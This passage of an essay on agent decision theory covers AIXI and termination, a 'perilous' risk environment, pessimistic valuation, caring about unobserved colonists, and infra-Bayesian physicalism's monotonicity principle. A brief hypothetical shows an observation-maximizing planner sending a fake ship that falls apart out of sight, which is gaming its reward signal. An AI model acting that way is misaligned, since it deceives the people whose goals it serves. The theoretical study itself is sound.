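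A policy's value is the sum of all possible future rewards, each multiplied by its probability and by a discount for how far off it is. The ordinary rewards have the same probabilities in both environments, and the death rewards are all zero, so the policy has the same value in both.

An agent can therefore take account of danger without a concept of death. But whether a value of zero is good or bad depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues show this for an agent that knows its environment and can choose an action certain to end its observations. That action has a value of zero. The agent won't take it if rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, every alternative is worth less than zero, so the agent takes the fatal action at once.

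Suppose a gardening robot gets a reward between 0 and 1 each day for how well it waters the plants, and it knows that driving into the pond would end its observations. Its engineer then subtracts 2 from every reward, so that rewards run from −2 to −1. The robot now drives into the pond, because every day it keeps running lowers its total, while the days after it stops count as zero. The engineer may not expect this, because in an environment that never ends, the change would lower the value of every policy by the same amount and so wouldn't affect the robot's choices. Doubling every reward would have made no difference even here, because the days after the robot stops would still count as zero.

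Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might limit the danger from very capable machines. A machine given such rewards would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of making itself more and more intelligent. They add that the machine would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to end would be hard.

### The perilous environment

Most risky actions are not certain to be fatal. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action ends the history with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, and the weight halves with each later reward.

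An agent that always takes the safe action gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to 1. An agent that always takes the risky action has a probability of $2^{-t}$ of receiving its $t$-th reward, so its expected total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} \times 2 = 2\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \dots\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The safe policy is better if an ending counts as zero. Suppose instead that each step after an ending counts as if it paid $m$. By step $t$ the history has ended with probability $1 - 2^{-t}$, which adds

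$$m \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}(1 - 2^{-t}) = m\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{2m}{3}$$

to the value of the risky policy.

| Value of each step after an ending | Always safe | Always risky | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 1 | 1 | 4/3 | Risky |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Risky |

Subtracting $m$ from every reward has the same effect on the choice. If the safe action gave a reward of 1/2 and the risky one gave 3/2, each policy would be worth 1/2, and the agent would again be indifferent. Choosing a scale for the rewards therefore also sets a value for endings, and it seems better to choose that value deliberately.

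Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function that assigns a value to every history, finite or endless. A writer could then give a higher utility to a life that ends after she finishes her novel than to one that ends halfway through. She would calculate her expected utility using the probabilities from their extension theorem.

They require the utility function to be *continuous*, meaning that the utilities of two histories must get closer together as the histories share a longer beginning. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, the agent gets a single reward of $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the step at which it first presses a button. The agent gets nothing if it never presses the button, but waiting one more step always gives a higher reward.

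Continuity also requires that a long enough finite life be worth almost as much as an endless one that starts the same way. An agent therefore can't give a utility of 1 to every endless life and 0 to every life that ends.

### If the observations don't end

The choice changes if the agent treats missing probability as an absent prediction rather than a chance of termination. It then expects to keep receiving rewards but doesn't know what they will be. The Choquet integral, the pessimistic rule for credal sets, assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation.

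In the perilous environment the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, as in the third row of the table. The risky policy then has a value of 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter mention only that this value is now more than 2/3, but it is also above 1, so the agent now prefers the risky policy.

The pessimistic rule assumes that some rewards will come and is pessimistic only about *which* ones. This leads the agent to take a risk that it would otherwise refuse. If the history can end, the risky policy still earns only 2/3 on average.

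The result also depends on which continuations count as possible. If 0 were a possible reward, the worst continuation would give no reward and the value would fall back to 2/3, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0. If the agent were instead sure that the risky action would keep giving 2, the policy's value would be 2. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the pessimistic value equals the usual one whenever rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward. With such rewards, we can't tell from AIXI's choices whether it expects to die or expects the worst.

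### Does ignorance justify pessimism?

Wyeth and Hutter don't think that ignorance alone justifies this pessimism, but the rule has a mathematical advantage. For a suitable utility function, a computer can approximate the rule's values from below, though this may fail if the agent assigns arbitrary utilities to endings. A value that is easier to approximate isn't necessarily the right one to act on.

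The researcher Vanessa Kosoy has a more substantial defence, based on *infra-Bayesianism*, her theory of agents that represent their beliefs as sets of distributions and maximise their worst-case expected utility. As she told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, the agent is guaranteed at least that much expected utility as long as the true environment is in the set.

Averaging over the set gives no such guarantee. Suppose the even bits of a sequence follow a rule and the odd bits don't match any of the agent's hypotheses. A Bayesian agent's errors about the odd bits can then prevent it from learning the rule for the even ones.

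This is a good reason to use sets of distributions, and to be pessimistic when one needs a guarantee, as an engineer does when she designs a dam. But a guarantee can require giving up large possible gains. If one action always yields 1 and another yields between 0.9 and 100 depending on the distribution, the pessimistic rule chooses the first.

In a footnote to *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth suggests a reason why the universal prior might favour pessimism. If a history has a short description, a short program can switch to the worst possible observations after it. The universal prior therefore gives the worst continuation a substantial probability, at least if a computer can work out which continuation is worst and the answer doesn't depend on the agent's actions. But a program that switches to the best possible observations can be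 just as short. Wyeth accepts this and thinks the universal prior may be closer to a rule that weighs the best case against the worst.

One reader of the essay argued that an agent can't optimise what it is uncertain about, so those outcomes will probably be about average, which is worse than what the agent could have arranged. This is a reason to expect a mediocre outcome, which is much better than the worst one.

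A reader of another post, *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, pointed out that even this milder pessimism sometimes fails. Random changes to a human body or a city nearly always make things worse, but meteorites falling on a minefield would clear some of the mines. Someone who has deliberately answered every question on a multiple-choice test wrongly can only gain by changing answers at random. The reader proposed that agents should expect outcomes to drift towards what chance would produce, rather than towards the worst possible outcome.

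### Paying for a colony you will never hear from

So far, every value in this section has depended on the agent's own history. But in Yudkowsky's colony ship example, the planner's history will be the same whether the colonists thrive or vanish. Suppose she loses 10 points by sending the ship, values a thriving colony at 100, and thinks it has a 90% chance of thriving. Sending the ship is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 points. If she cared only about what she would observe herself, it would be worth −10. Likewise, an agent that cared only about its own observations would shut the victim in the sealed box for any reward, however small.

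We could try giving the second kind of planner 20 points when she sees the ship leave, and she would then send it. But if she could get an identical-looking ship for 5 points that fell apart as soon as it was out of reach, she would end up with more points by sending that one, and she would never observe anything that gave her a reason to regret it.

An agent with a utility for each history can imitate concern for the colonists, but it has to put its beliefs about them into the utility function. Let $U(\nu, h)$ be how good things are if hypothesis $\nu$ is true and the agent's history is $h$, and let

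$$u(h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\, U(\nu, h)$$

An agent makes the same choices whether it maximises the expected value of $u$ or of $U$. In the example, the history "ship sent, nothing heard since" gets 90 points for the colony because the planner is 90% confident that the colony thrives.

The formula includes the weights of hypotheses that predict the same observations, such as standard physics and the theory that ships cease to exist once they are out of reach. The ratio of these weights affects whether the planner should spend points on the ship, but not what she predicts. She should send it if she gives the colony more than a 10% chance of thriving, and keep her points if she gives it a lower chance.

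Agents that care about things they can't observe can even engage in a kind of trade. Kosoy describes two agents in separate universes that can never communicate. One likes apples but lives where only bananas grow well, and the other has the opposite problem. If each can work out how the other reasons, both may choose to grow the fruit the other prefers. Neither will ever see the fruit grown for it, so the trade makes sense only if each cares how much of its preferred fruit exists in the other's universe.

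Even an agent that cares about the colonists may have trouble finding them in its hypotheses. In his essay, Wyeth points out that a program can predict AIXI's observations without including the details of anything AIXI doesn't perceive. He doesn't think this denies that those things exist, since the program may just be an efficient way to run an approximately correct model. But an agent that searches the program for happy colonists to count may find none.

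### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel give the agent hypotheses about the whole world instead of its own observations, partly to avoid a mistake that AIXI-like agents can make. If someone throws a towel over such an agent's camera, the agent takes seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black, since this is a simple hypothesis about a stream of images. As a hypothesis about the world, it is very complicated, because it has to single out one camera among all other physical objects.

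Each hypothesis in their theory connects the whole history of the physical world to a *computational universe*, which assigns an output to every program. It specifies the result of 7 × 9, for example, and how a person would respond to a certain sight if a program describes that person's brain exactly. The agent is uncertain about both the physical world and the computational universe, and it chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case expected *loss* (the opposite of utility).

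The agent then needs to know which programs the physical world is running. In Kosoy and Appel's *bridge transform*, this roughly means the programs whose output makes a difference to how the world would look.

Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.8 if a program outputs 1, and with probability 0.3 if it outputs 0. Whatever the output, the lamp has at least a 0.3 chance of being on and at least a 0.2 chance of being off. These add up to an overlap of 0.5, which is the part of the forecast that doesn't depend on the program, so the probability that the program isn't running is at most 0.5. If the two forecasts had no overlap, the program would certainly be running.

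The agent finds itself in a world by looking for its own source code. Suppose it would raise either its left or its right hand on seeing a red room. If the world would look different depending on which hand it chose, the world is running the agent's code with a red room as input, so the agent should expect to see one. Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies therefore doesn't matter, because the world either runs a program with a given input or it doesn't.

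The agent's loss depends on which programs run and what they output, so the planner can care directly about the colonists' lives, considered as computations. If the ship vanishes on the way, nothing in the physical world depends on what the colonists would have done next, so their later lives don't run, whether or not the planner could ever find out.

Surprisingly, this implies that a perfect simulation of the colony would be just as good as the colony itself. It also implies that the planner would have no reason to pay for the ship if exactly the same lives were already running elsewhere, since running them again would add nothing.

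### The monotonicity principle

The original theory also forbids a preference that most people have, which is that some programs not run. The bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't. In the lamp example, the probability that the program is running is anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Kosoy and Appel explain that a more detailed description of the world might always reveal computations that a coarser one missed. Kosoy gives the example of something smaller than quantum fields that encodes large numbers of suffering people.

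Combined with worst-case reasoning, this gives the agent no reason to prevent anything from running. Suppose closing the sealed box also gets a child an ice cream (*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* has a similar example). The agent assigns a loss of 100 to the victim's torture, whether it runs once or many times, and the ice cream reduces the total loss by 1.

| | Loss if the same torture already runs somewhere hidden | Loss if it doesn't | Worst case |
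|---|---|---|---|
| Close the box | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Leave it open | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The agent closes the box because it can't rule out the hidden torture. In the worst case, leaving the box open would save nobody and deprive the child of an ice cream.

Under the general rule, which Kosoy and Appel call the *monotonicity principle*, running more programs can never make things worse. They prove that an agent given a loss function that breaks this rule behaves as if it had one that obeys the rule. Such an agent can't wish that any experience, its own or anyone else's, had never occurred.

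The principle also determines the value of termination. Suppose an agent cares only about two experiences of its own, seeing a red room and seeing a green one. Its loss must be greatest if it has neither and smallest if it has both. Death gives it neither, so death is the worst outcome for any selfish agent of this kind. The engineer could make termination the best outcome for the gardening robot by subtracting 2 from every reward, but no choice of losses can make death the best outcome for this agent.

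If an agent has several successors, the monotonicity principle implies that another copy can never make things worse. In the loss function that Kosoy and Appel propose for selfish agents, only the best-off copy matters. If one robot vacuum cleaner had an excellent day and its twin had a terrible one, the original would count the day as excellent. This resembles David Lewis's view that one surviving branch is good enough. Kosoy and Appel admit that this loss function is somewhat arbitrary, unlike the monotonicity principle.

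### Can people have forbidden preferences?

Kosoy and Appel found the principle odd and listed four possible responses. They thought the most plausible was that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists. The second was that something is wrong with the theory, and the last was that we should simply accept the principle.

The third response is that an agent should always give some probability to surviving death in some unexpected way, because it has never died before. If these possible afterlives aren't all terrible, dying isn't quite the worst thing that could happen. This might explain why some people would rather die than suffer. But someone who is sure that nothing follows death can have the same preference, and that preference doesn't seem confused.

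*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the trouble comes from worst-case reasoning, not from physicalism. The argument needs only one further assumption, that torturing more exact copies of a person in the same way is worse, but less than proportionally so. If, for example, the badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, and the agent assumes that a trillion hidden copies are already suffering, one more is only about half a millionth as bad as the first. The agent assumes no hidden copies of the ice cream, because those would be good, so the ice cream keeps its full value.

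Kosoy replied that the agent must also think anything might be running somewhere. Her theory assumes this because it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. She conjectures that this matters for learning, but no one knows whether it is necessary.

Another reader worried that an agent which always assumed the worst would do terrible things, since almost anything would be an improvement. The reply was that the agent would soon look around and see, for example, that its chair wasn't broken. This is a fair defence of pessimism about things the agent can check, but it doesn't help with the sealed box, because by assumption the agent can't see the torture hidden there.

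### Removing the principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later presented a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle, using mathematics it credits to Kosoy. It replaces the original bridge transform with a *conservative* one, which roughly considers only the possibilities in which no more programs run than the hypothesis requires. In the lamp example, the program then has a 0.5 chance of running, whereas the original transform allowed anything from 0.5 to 1.

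The agent can now believe that a program isn't running, so it can prefer a world where the program doesn't run. If its hypotheses give no reason to think that the victim's torture is running somewhere else, leaving the box open has a loss of 0 and closing it has a loss of 99, so the agent leaves it open. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice about additional invisibles, since the agent's choice no longer depends on suffering that its beliefs don't imply.

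A selfish agent also has more freedom in how it treats its copies. It could care about the worst-off one, for example, or about some kind of average.

Kosoy and Appel had considered a fix like this in their original post and warned that the theory would lose a useful property. With the original transform, an agent that narrows down its beliefs never has to consider a possibility it had already ruled out, but the conservative transform doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a program has two possible outputs and the physical world has only one possible state. The conservative transform implies that the program isn't running if the agent knows nothing about the output, but that it is running once the agent learns that the output is 1.

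It isn't clear how much this matters. Kosoy and Appel expected that losing this property would make learning harder, but neither post proves that a physicalist agent of either kind would learn well. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the missing theory of learning the biggest remaining gap.
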